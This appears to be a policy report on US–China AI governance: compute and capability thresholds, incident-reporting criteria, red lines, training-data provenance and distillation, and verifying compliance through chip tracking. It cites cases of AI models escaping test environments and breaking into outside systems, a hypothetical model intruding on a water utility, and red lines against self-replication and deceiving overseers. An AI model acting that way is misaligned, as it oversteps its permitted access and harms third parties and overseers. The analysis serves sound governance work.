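The simplest problem with a compute threshold is that algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds a year, as the proposed superintelligence treaty estimates, then matching a model that takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 1.2 × 10²⁵ next year and 4 × 10²⁴ the year after. The later model would be just as dangerous but well under the EU threshold.

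Distillation has a similar effect. If a developer trains a model of 20 billion parameters on five trillion tokens, many of them written by a much larger model, the formula gives 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a seventeenth of the EU threshold. This figure excludes the computation that went into the larger model, although the smaller model has gained some of the larger one's ability.

Models can also become more capable after training if they have more time to reason, as AISI found with long cyberattacks. The total for training computation does not include this extra computation, so a model that is fairly harmless when it uses little computation to reason can be dangerous when it uses a lot.

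The EU threshold covers more and more ordinary models because companies keep buying more computing power. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, which dates from 2023. The Commission can change it without a new law. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, and experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. A higher threshold would free many unremarkable models from the stricter duties, but it would miss a few more small models with dangerous abilities than the current one does.

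The United States and China face a further difficulty in agreeing on a common compute threshold. American export controls limit China's computing power, which gives Chinese developers a strong reason to get more capability from each unit of compute. The threshold might then cover an American model but miss an equally capable Chinese one, and American negotiators would be right to object.

Compute thresholds still have advantages for rival governments, which can apply them without sharing dangerous tests and publish the figure without revealing a secret. A compute threshold makes most sense as a trigger for testing a model, with later decisions based on the test results.

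### Thresholds based on ability

A capability threshold avoids these problems because it applies to what a model can do, however its developer achieved it. But someone has to define the ability in words. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set its "High" level for biology at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to make a known threat, where "counterfactual" means help beyond what they could have got without the model. The framework did not quantify "meaningful".

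A numerical threshold would help less than governments might hope, because they would also have to agree on whether to measure relative or absolute increases in risk. Suppose two governments agreed to act on any model that doubled a novice's chance of making a pathogen. The threshold would cover both a model that raised the chance from 1% to 2% and one that raised it from 30% to 60%. Among a thousand people who tried, the first model would lead to ten more successes and the second to 300 more. If the governments instead set the threshold at an increase of ten percentage points, it would cover only the second model, but they might regret ignoring the first if each success could start a pandemic.

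Governments would also have to agree on what to compare a model with. OpenAI chose the tools available in 2021, which keeps the baseline fixed. Anthropic, when it defended Fable 5, compared the model with everything people could already use, including other AI models. That is reasonable in a single case, since banning one model achieves little if an equivalent is free to download. But if every model is judged this way, danger can build up in small steps. If each new model raised an attacker's chance of success by a fifth over the previous one, each release might look unimportant, but after ten releases the chance would be about six times higher.

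Negotiators could also draw different conclusions from the same comparison with human experts. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scored far above the experts on SecureBio's virology questions. A negotiator who wanted a strict rule could treat the expert score as the threshold, while one who wanted a lenient rule could reply that answering questions is not the same as doing laboratory work.

Developers and their governments also have an incentive to test weakly, because crossing a threshold costs the developer money and may make its country lose a lead, while a low score does neither. One remedy is to reverse the burden of proof, so that a developer must add safeguards unless it can show that its model is below the threshold. Anthropic did this voluntarily in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological misuse. The company had not shown that the model crossed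 its threshold but could no longer rule it out. Under such a rule, a developer gains nothing from careless tests, because they cannot show that a model is below the threshold. The drawback is that the rule may soon cover every strong model, including many that are safe.

Company thresholds also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI judged that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the danger. This is a good argument for a common threshold, since a company that expects its rivals to stop at the same point has less reason to make exceptions for itself. Such exceptions also mean that one company ignoring the threshold could weaken the commitments of all the others.

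### A threshold that one side keeps secret

The American government has a capability threshold, but it has classified the benchmark behind it. According to the Asia Society, officials feared that publishing the threshold could reveal sensitive information about offensive and defensive cyber operations. Anyone who knew that the threshold was set at one kind of attack could infer that American defences can cope with anything easier. The NSA, whose director applies the threshold, also conducts cyber operations, so the abilities it considers dangerous may partly reflect its own.

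The order, as the White House published it, lets agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not mention sharing them with other governments.

China could hardly agree to a threshold that the United States keeps secret. Chinese officials would not know whether a Chinese model was close to crossing it, or whether the NSA was treating American and Chinese models alike. If the United States revealed the threshold, a Chinese developer could train a model to score just below it, and Chinese intelligence would learn which abilities most worried the US government.

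The two governments could instead agree on a public test to stand in for the classified benchmark. For example, they might promise to consult each other whenever a model takes over an agreed simulated company network without human help. Each could keep stricter secret tests for its own use. The public test would be cruder than the benchmark, and the governments would have to replace it often because developers could train for it. But it would fit a suggestion by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, reported by EconoTimes, that cooperation might start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

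### When an accident deserves a warning

The US–China incident channel also needs a threshold, which the two governments may have to apply within hours. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and a shared understanding of how to respond. Either country could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack.

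Suppose an American company is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. Because of a mistake in the test network, the model reaches the internet and gets into the computers of a water utility in a Chinese city. It reads some files but changes nothing. The company notices six days later.

The American government first has to find out that a model still in testing poses a threat. EU officials have already had this problem. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post" (Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, translated from Chinese). Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a legal duty to report such threats in the United States, but his regime is for incidents after deployment, so it would not cover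 a model in testing.

Once American officials know that a model has broken into a system, they have to establish whose system it was, what the model read or copied, and whether it left anything behind that still works. They also have to decide how much to admit. To give the Chinese a useful warning, they would have to say which computers to check, which would reveal that an unreleased American model can break into them.

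Chinese officials would need most of the same facts, but they would also need to know whether the incident was really an accident, since a state caught spying could blame a runaway model. Conversely, a document published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent. They could have only minutes to decide if a military or nuclear network is involved, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026).

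Whether the company's accident would count as an incident depends on the definition. *Incident reporting*, an undated proposal for a US–China system, lists disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour as one of its triggers. The World Internet Conference report defines an AI incident by its consequences, such as injury, property loss or infringement of rights.

| Possible criterion | Does the break-in at the water utility count? |
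|---|---|
| A threat to national security, as in the American proposal of September | Probably, but each government would decide for itself |
| Harmful consequences, as in the World Internet Conference report | Unclear, since the model damaged nothing |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury, one of California's criteria | No |
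| Any unauthorised access to a system in the other country | Yes |

Criteria based on harm exclude near misses, but a foreign government that finds an intruder in its water system will react even if no harm has occurred. The last criterion includes these cases, but it would also require governments to report a model that guessed the password of an abandoned website. A sensible compromise would cover any unauthorised access to listed kinds of system, such as water, power, hospitals and military networks, whether or not it caused harm. Negotiators could base the list on the infrastructure that Xiao wants the two governments to protect.

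The reporting deadline also has to run from discovery. *Incident reporting* gives governments 48 hours from the incident itself, which in this case would run out four days before the company noticed anything. The proposal asks for a single message covering a description of the model, the nature of the failure, whether it is contained, its impact and the planned follow-up. A first notice could identify only which system the model entered and whether it is still active, with the rest to come later. Existing lines can also be slow. According to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, the two militaries' telephone link requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call.

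A similar accident has already happened between friendly countries. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government system for health statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Chinese officials might have been slower to accept that finding if the system had belonged to their health ministry.

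Some events will look too small to report individually but together form a worrying pattern. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado argue that criteria should also cover patterns, and that a trigger works only if the people responsible for it have the data to detect it. In the water utility case, the company would have the logs and the utility would have the evidence of damage, so neither government could apply a detailed rule by itself.

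Cold War practice offers a partial model. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. The centers still keep a line open around the clock, and many of their messages concern events that treaties define exactly. A 1988 agreement, for instance, requires each side to announce long-range ballistic missile launches at least 24 hours ahead. A planned missile launch is easy to recognise and has a date, but the company in the example did not know that its model had left the test.

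The talks on naval and air encounters between the United States and China may be a closer comparison. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, conclude from them that such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. Officials who met regularly could work through invented cases like this one to find out where their definitions differ before a real accident.

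### Red lines from scientists in both countries

Scientists have gone further than governments in naming what AI should never do. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers in the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on five red lines. Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University are among the Chinese signatories of the group's statements, as the Asia Society notes. In short, no AI system should:

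- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four

The agreement shows that experts on both sides fear much the same things, but its lines are vague as thresholds. No test could settle what it means to gain power "unduly", and "substantially" has the same problem as OpenAI's "meaningful". The first line is clearer, because an inspector could ask who approved a copy. But developers now use models to help build their successors, with full approval, and the line doesn't specify how much of that work humans must do.

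The red line on cyberattacks has become outdated fastest. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards, even though it can take over a simulated company network without human help. OpenAI has arguably crossed the red line already if it covers what a model can do, but the safeguards may prevent a violation if it covers only what the public can get the model to do. The scientists did not have to choose between these readings in 2024, but a government would have to choose one when deciding whether to stop a release.

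In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, a group of American and Chinese security experts proposed a narrower list: putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over consequential cyberattacks and opening a hotline for incidents with autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. Wright (2026), in *Nuclear Experts Offer China and US Solutions for AI Risks*, links the proposals to a Brookings Institution report on military AI. The nuclear rule is the most precise because it depends on the target and doesn't require measuring an AI's ability. But neither military will give the other a full list of the networks that control its nuclear weapons. The cyberattack rule would also need a definition of "consequential".

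The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tried to make red lines testable. In July 2025 it published a framework with Concordia AI that pairs each red line, an intolerable level of risk, with a "yellow line" that serves as an early warning. The laboratory tested recent models that month and found that some had crossed a yellow line but none had crossed a red one. Rival governments may find yellow lines easier to agree on, because a government whose model crosses one might only have to test it again and tell the other side that it is doing so, whereas stopping at a red line means giving up a product or a lead.

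## Whether the origin of training data can be declared and checked

A data declaration covers how a developer made a model, whereas tests and thresholds apply to the finished model. The EU, California and China already require developers to keep or publish some form of data declaration. Each wrote its rules for a different audience, so a developer could comply with all three and still not tell a rival government what that government most wants to know.

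### What three sets of rules reveal

The EU's AI Act requires a training-data summary even for free and open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. The summary covers every stage of training and is due by the day the model goes on the market. Its main purpose is to help copyright owners, and people whose personal data a developer may have used, to enforce their rights.

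California's AB 2013 has also required developers to publish documentation of their training data since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* reproduces the current text, which lists twelve items to document, including the sources or owners of the datasets and the dates when the developer first used them.

China's disclosure rules mainly serve regulators. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to use lawful data sources and to explain the origin, scale and type of their data when the authorities ask. Two national standards that took effect on 1 November 2025 add detail. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets basic requirements for AI services, and its *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence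 pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) specifies what records to keep.

| Field | EU summary | California's AB 2013 | Chinese standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees it | The public | The public | The developer, assessors and regulators |
| Websites | The top 10% of domains, by amount of content taken | Sources or owners, in a "high-level summary" | The address of each site or page |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer has licences, and for what type of content | Whether it bought or licensed the data | Contracts and proof of where the data came from |
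| Amount | One of three broad ranges for each type of data | Number of data points, which can be a range | Scale, if regulators ask |
| User data | Whether the developer used it, and from which products | Whether the data includes personal information | Proof of each user's authorisation |
| Output of other AI models | Names of any models on the market that produced it | Whether the developer used synthetic data | Provider, version, date and an identifier, for fine-tuning data |
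| Filtering | Steps to remove illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why | Results of sampling and filtering |

The European form is the most useful to outsiders, but it leaves large gaps. For text, the middle of the three size ranges runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A developer that scraped 10 million domains would list only 1 million, probably leaving out most small blogs. The European Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell the owners of unlisted sites, on request, whether they used the owners' work.

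Many of California's disclosure items require little more than a yes or no. The law also exempts models built for national security and available only to federal agencies, and a rival government would especially want to know about those models.

China's standards, as written, are stricter. A developer must sample each source before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Assessors then manually check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and use software to check at least 10% of the total. At least 96% of the items checked manually and 98% of those checked by software must pass.

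These samples reliably reveal common problems. If 5% of a dataset were unacceptable, the assessors would fail it more than 99% of the time. But if one document in a million described how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a sample of 4,000 would have a 0.4% chance of including one. The assessors are also not specifically looking for such documents. The 29 kinds of content that count towards the limits include subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement, but none is specifically about laboratory methods or hacking techniques.

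One Chinese rule requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, which would allow no more than 100 sources of, say, Chinese text. This is hard to take literally, because a developer that collects text from millions of websites could not comply if each site counted as a source.

Enforcement is limited in the EU, California and China. The EU's AI Office can check whether a company filled in the form correctly, but will not check individual works. Companies whose models were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary. California's AB 2013 sets no penalties and doesn't make clear which agency should enforce it, according to Conventus Law. The Chinese standards are formally recommendations, although the basic one supports the registration system. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) questions how far companies will follow them while rushing to release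 new models.

### The distillation dispute

American officials are more concerned about distillation than about any of these public summaries. Microsoft researchers noticed in 2024 that people apparently linked to DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

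The companies made more detailed accusations in February 2026. In a memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities, according to Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to the committee. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate technique but objects to how these companies obtained the material.

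The White House repeated the charge in an April memo and planned to share intelligence with American developers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, argued that the copied models' abilities might not last as companies got better at detecting distillation. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

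On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the advisory matched some American models to Chinese ones, such as Claude Fable 5 to Moonshot's Kimi-K3. The agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction, but SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state had directed it.

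The agencies linked DeepSeek's campaign to its V3 and R1 models, but most of the American models they listed for DeepSeek, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after the first versions of V3 and R1, so they could have contributed only to later updates. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

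The number of tokens is a poor measure of that contribution. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. But developers use far less data for fine-tuning, and a small set of carefully worked solutions can teach a model a great deal about how to reason.

The strongest evidence that the practice is widespread comes from Chinese documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own. Other researchers can check documents of this kind, whereas the figures for fraudulent accounts depend on the American companies' own records.

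China's commerce ministry called the September allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Anthropic also considers the technique legitimate. Its allegation is that Chinese companies used false accounts and broke the terms of service, which the ministry does not rebut by calling distillation common.

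The United States would therefore want a provenance rule that exposes distillation. China would want one that does not treat distillation as theft, and could reasonably ask American companies to be equally open about the books, articles and Chinese models they have used.

Existing rules cover part of what Washington wants. China's data standard tells developers to record the provider and version of any AI service whose output they collect for fine-tuning. A Chinese company that followed it while training on Claude's answers would have a file confirming the American accusation, but Washington has no right to see that file. In Europe, the same company would have to name Claude publicly. If it instead bought a private dataset that nobody had created on its behalf, the European form would let it describe the dataset in general terms, without naming the model that generated it.

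### Auditing documents and licences

The simplest way to check a declaration is to compare it with the developer's records. Under the Chinese standards, an assessor samples at least 1,000 items from each type of source and looks for the web address, dataset name or user authorisation that should accompany each one. The assessor also reviews at least 10% of the contracts for purchased data. These checks require staff time and access to the developer's files, but little computing power.

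A developer that copied a dataset's licence from a popular hosting site into its declaration would often mislead an inspector without meaning to. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that these sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them. When the sites did give a licence, it was wrong more than half the time.

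Sampling also has limits. If one item in 1,000 has no lawful source, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 10%. More seriously, the assessor samples only the data the company presents, so an audit can show that the declared data is properly documented, but not that the company declared everything.

### Testing whether a model has seen a text

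An inspector can use a membership test to check a model for undeclared training data. Language models tend to assign higher probabilities to each next token in text from their training data than in similar text they were not trained on. The inspector measures these probabilities for a particular document and decides whether they are suspiciously high. The test takes little computation, since the model only has to process the document once or a few times, but the inspector needs access to the model's probabilities, which many companies do not reveal.

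Tests of whether a document was in a model's training data usually work poorly on large models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several of these tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In most settings, the tests barely did better than guessing. A large model is typically trained on each document only once or a few times, so any one document leaves little trace. Documents outside the training data also often resemble those in it, so the two are hard to tell apart.

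Even a much better test could mislead. Suppose a test catches half of the documents that a developer used and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If an inspector ran it on 10,000 documents, 100 of which the developer had used, it would produce 50 correct flags and 99 false ones, so about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an inspector cannot measure how often a test gives false alarms, because that would require an otherwise identical model that had not trained on the text. They suggest planting random strings instead. An author could generate 1,000 strings, include one in the published text and keep the others secret. A model that had not trained on the published string would have only a one in 1,000 chance of assigning it a higher probability than all the others.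 This works only for text that the author marked before the developer collected it.

A similar idea can help detect distillation. A company can give its model's answers a statistical watermark, a slight preference for certain words that readers do not notice. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that a model trained on such answers picks up detectable traces of the watermark. Even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, the chance of error was below one in 100,000. However, anyone could publish watermarked answers on the open web, so a positive result would not show how the developer had obtained them. A Chinese company would also have to trust an American competitor's account of its own watermark.

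### Committing to a record in advance

Another approach is to lock the training record before anyone has a reason to change it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this proof of training data. It relies on cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can practically work out the contents from the code.

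The developer divides training into segments and saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each one. It gives the inspector hashes of the data, code, random settings and checkpoints. Later the inspector chooses segments at random, and the developer gives the inspector the files for those segments. The inspector checks the files against the hashes, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the result with the recorded checkpoint.

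A check that requires less computation relies on a finding by Choi and colleagues that models temporarily fit the data they were just trained on unusually well. If a checkpoint doesn't show this effect for the data the developer declared for that segment of training, the inspector has reason to suspect a false record and can rerun the segment. Their methods caught all known attacks on an earlier type of training proof, but that doesn't guarantee they would catch new ones.

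How much of the training run an inspector must repeat depends on how much cheating the inspector needs to catch. The following figures assume that the run has 1,000 equal segments and that repeating a false segment always exposes it.

| Share of the run repeated | Chance of catching 1 false segment | 10 false segments | 100 false segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | Over 99% |
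| 25% | 25% | 94% | Nearly 100% |

DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's training at about $5.6 million. Repeating 5% of that run would cost about $280,000, which a government could easily afford, but 5% of a $1 billion run would cost $50 million. An inspector would very likely notice if a tenth of the record were false but would probably miss a single false segment, which is a serious weakness if the developer has something small to hide.

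Repeating a segment also rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because chips round and add them in different orders. The inspector has to allow for some difference, and a cheat could try to keep its changes small enough to fall within that allowance. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) obtained identical results on three kinds of Nvidia chip, but their largest model had 117 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. Matching results would be harder for American inspectors who wanted to use Nvidia chips to repeat a run done on Huawei chips.

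If everything matches, the inspector knows that this data produced these weights. The staff of the proposed superintelligence treaty would need that assurance. But a hash doesn't show whether a book was licensed or stolen, so the inspector still needs to audit the licences. A company could also train one model on the answers of a rival's model, then use it to write the training data for the next. The European form includes a question about a developer's own unreleased models partly to prevent this. Repeating segments of the training also gives the inspector access to some of the developer's data and weights, which raises the same secrecy problems as any inspection of a rival's models.

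### Why provenance is only part of safety

A provenance record can help with some dangers. China's data standard requires developers to keep training batches separate and label them, so an investigator who finds strange behaviour has somewhere to start looking. It also recommends checking for data planted to corrupt the model, but a company can pass the assessment without doing so. With a record of distillation, testers would also know which other model's abilities to look for.

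However, a clean record of its training data does not make a model safe, so governments would still have to test the finished model. Recent research has shown that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misbehave. A model can also combine harmless facts into a dangerous plan, or look up information its developer removed from the data. Much of current models' training consists of practising tasks and receiving scores, so a list of documents describes only part of what shaped them.

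### Secrets, copyright and scale

Developers object that their choice of data is a trade secret. Two companies with similar computing power can produce quite different models because one selects better data. In response, the Commission asks developers for less detail about licensed and private data than about public datasets, and does not require them to disclose the exact mixture. In California, xAI is challenging AB 2013 in court, partly because it thinks the law threatens its trade secrets. According to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, commentators at the Institute for Law & AI think that argument is weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to comply. Their compliance shows that a company can publish a summary without losing its advantage, though possibly because the summary reveals so little. A record detailed enough to settle the distillation dispute would be much more sensitive.

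Copyright causes a more direct conflict, because a developer that lists a pirated library in its declaration gives copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit. Governments could encourage honesty by keeping declarations confidential and barring their use in court, but copyright owners would then lose the benefit that the European form was meant to give them. A public summary for copyright owners and a separate confidential one for governments, covering distillation and dangerous material, might work better. Companies would still fear leaks, and some might decide it was safer not to record their data sources at all.

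Describing where each document came from is harder than handling the amount of data, because it requires good records from the start. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens and the average document has 1,000 tokens, it has 15 billion documents, too many for any agency to read. But a common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for all 15 billion would need about 480 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary computer drive. Inspectors could then concentrate on the much smaller fine-tuning sets, where distilled material would be especially valuable.

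### A declaration that two rivals might exchange

The following declaration is an illustration. Neither government has proposed it, and the objections are guesses based on their positions so far.

| Field | What a developer would declare | What the United States might refuse | What China might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and a hash of the final weights | Listing unreleased or military models | Listing unreleased or military models |
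| Amount of data | A range for each stage of training | Ranges narrow enough to reveal a company's methods | Figures that reveal how much computing power it has |
| Main sources | Shares of web pages, licensed works, user data and AI output | Titles that would help copyright plaintiffs | Names of state datasets |
| Other companies' models | Provider, version, amount and how the developer got access | A rule that covered Chinese companies' terms but not false accounts | Any entry that could lead to sanctions |
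| Dangerous material | Categories removed, without titles or addresses | Counting political censorship as a safety measure | A definition of harm that excluded political content |
| Record-keeping | A hash of the full record, and who holds it | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Checks | The home regulator opens a random sample if the other side asks | Requests about classified models | Requests that reach beyond the sample |

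The field on other companies' models would be the hardest to agree on. The United States has little reason to sign without it, while a Chinese company that filled it in honestly might end up on a trade blacklist. One compromise would be to apply the field only to models trained after an agreed date and promise not to impose sanctions based on honest entries. The United States would have to give up punishing what it regards as theft, and China would have to accept that it is legitimate to ask how a company obtains another model's answers.

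The record-keeping field is the easiest place to start, because a hash of the records reveals almost nothing about the data. Each government could require its developers to deposit a hash with a domestic regulator and send a copy to the other government. If a model later caused a serious incident, its developer could open the relevant records and show that nobody had altered them since the deposit. The other government would still need its rival's consent to see the records, and would have to trust that the developer had kept them honestly.

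## Whether compliance can be verified without exposing secrets

A developer that opened its training records to a rival government, even after an accident, might give away its most valuable methods. Every way of checking compliance has this problem. An inspector must see enough to detect a breach, but not enough to copy the model, learn how the developer trained it or discover what an army uses it for. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A good training method may be only a few lines of code, which an inspector could memorise.

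*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks. They have to check that a country's declared uses of computing power follow the rules, and that it has no undeclared ones. Developers can help with the first task by proving claims about their own models, but it is much harder to prove that no secret data centre exists.

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness in late 2026 |
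|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and tracking sales | Missing or undeclared chips | Possible now with access; chips that report their own location need better security |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared sites | Available now |
| Visits to data centres | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Available now, if the host agrees |
| Workload checks | Whether chips are training a model or only running one | Small pilots |
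| Tests in sealed hardware | Whether a particular model got a particular score | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Insiders, interviews and spying | Any kind of breach | Available now, with unknown reliability |

### Finding the chips

Most proposals start with chips because, according to a UN brief (2025), computing power is measurable and only a few companies have much of it. In the simplest version, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is concentrated and many small sites can work together as a single large one.

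A chip could also report its location. A server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow down the location without revealing the exact building. But someone who extracted the key could put it in another device at the declared site while the chip worked elsewhere.

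The United States already struggles to track chips from its own leading supplier, Nvidia. In 2024 it began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, as part of a wider inquiry into firms suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Chinese developers can rent chips in a third country, so even a perfect count of the chips inside China would miss some of the chips they use.

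American inspectors would also need China's help to count the chips that Huawei makes, and small errors would matter. If a country had four million advanced chips and inspectors missed 1% of them, the 40,000 uncounted chips could train a very large model.

### How visible a large training run is

Suppose a government secretly trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount at which California's law applies. It uses chips that can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly like Nvidia's H100, and gets useful work from 40% of that capacity. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip performs:

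10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The government would therefore need 10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹), or about 32,000 chips. At the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, the chips would cost about $1 billion. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the cluster would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes. A new building with that demand would be hard to hide from satellites or anyone with access to the grid's records.

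But the government may not need a new building. Developers are now planning data centres that draw a gigawatt, and Finke cites a plan to build the fastest in 12 months. The secret run would take up less than 5% of such a site. Satellites would show the site but not what that small share of its chips was doing. If the run used every chip there, it would take about four days.

The government could also spread the work across several sites or take longer over it.

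| Plan | Chips at each site | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days at one site | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 90 days at seven sites | 4,600 | 6 megawatts |
| One year at one site | 7,900 | 11 megawatts |
| One year at seven sites | 1,100 | 1.6 megawatts |

These figures assume that distant sites work together without losing efficiency, which overstates what a cheat could do. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately make nearly the same assumption in *Verification for International AI Governance*, so that their proposals would still work if distributed training improved. Scher and Thiergart also warn that sites with about 5,000 chips could combine for one large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

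Spreading the work over more sites makes each one less conspicuous, but the government still has to obtain 32,000 chips, so chip accounting can work where satellites fail. A longer run needs fewer chips but gives insiders more time to report it, and in an open race the model might be out of date by the end. Under an effective ban, the delay would matter much less to the government because its rivals would have stopped. Chips five times as fast would also reduce the number needed for the 90-day run to about 6,400.

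### Working out what the chips are doing

An inspector cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job, including who ran it, on which chips and with what code or model. Each company would sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that do not, then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check.

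Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version would not withstand companies with a strong reason to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to show that a company had cut its capability research from two-thirds of its computing power to a fifth. It would not be enough to enforce a ban, because 6% of the chips at a company with a million is 60,000, nearly twice as many as the secret run needs.

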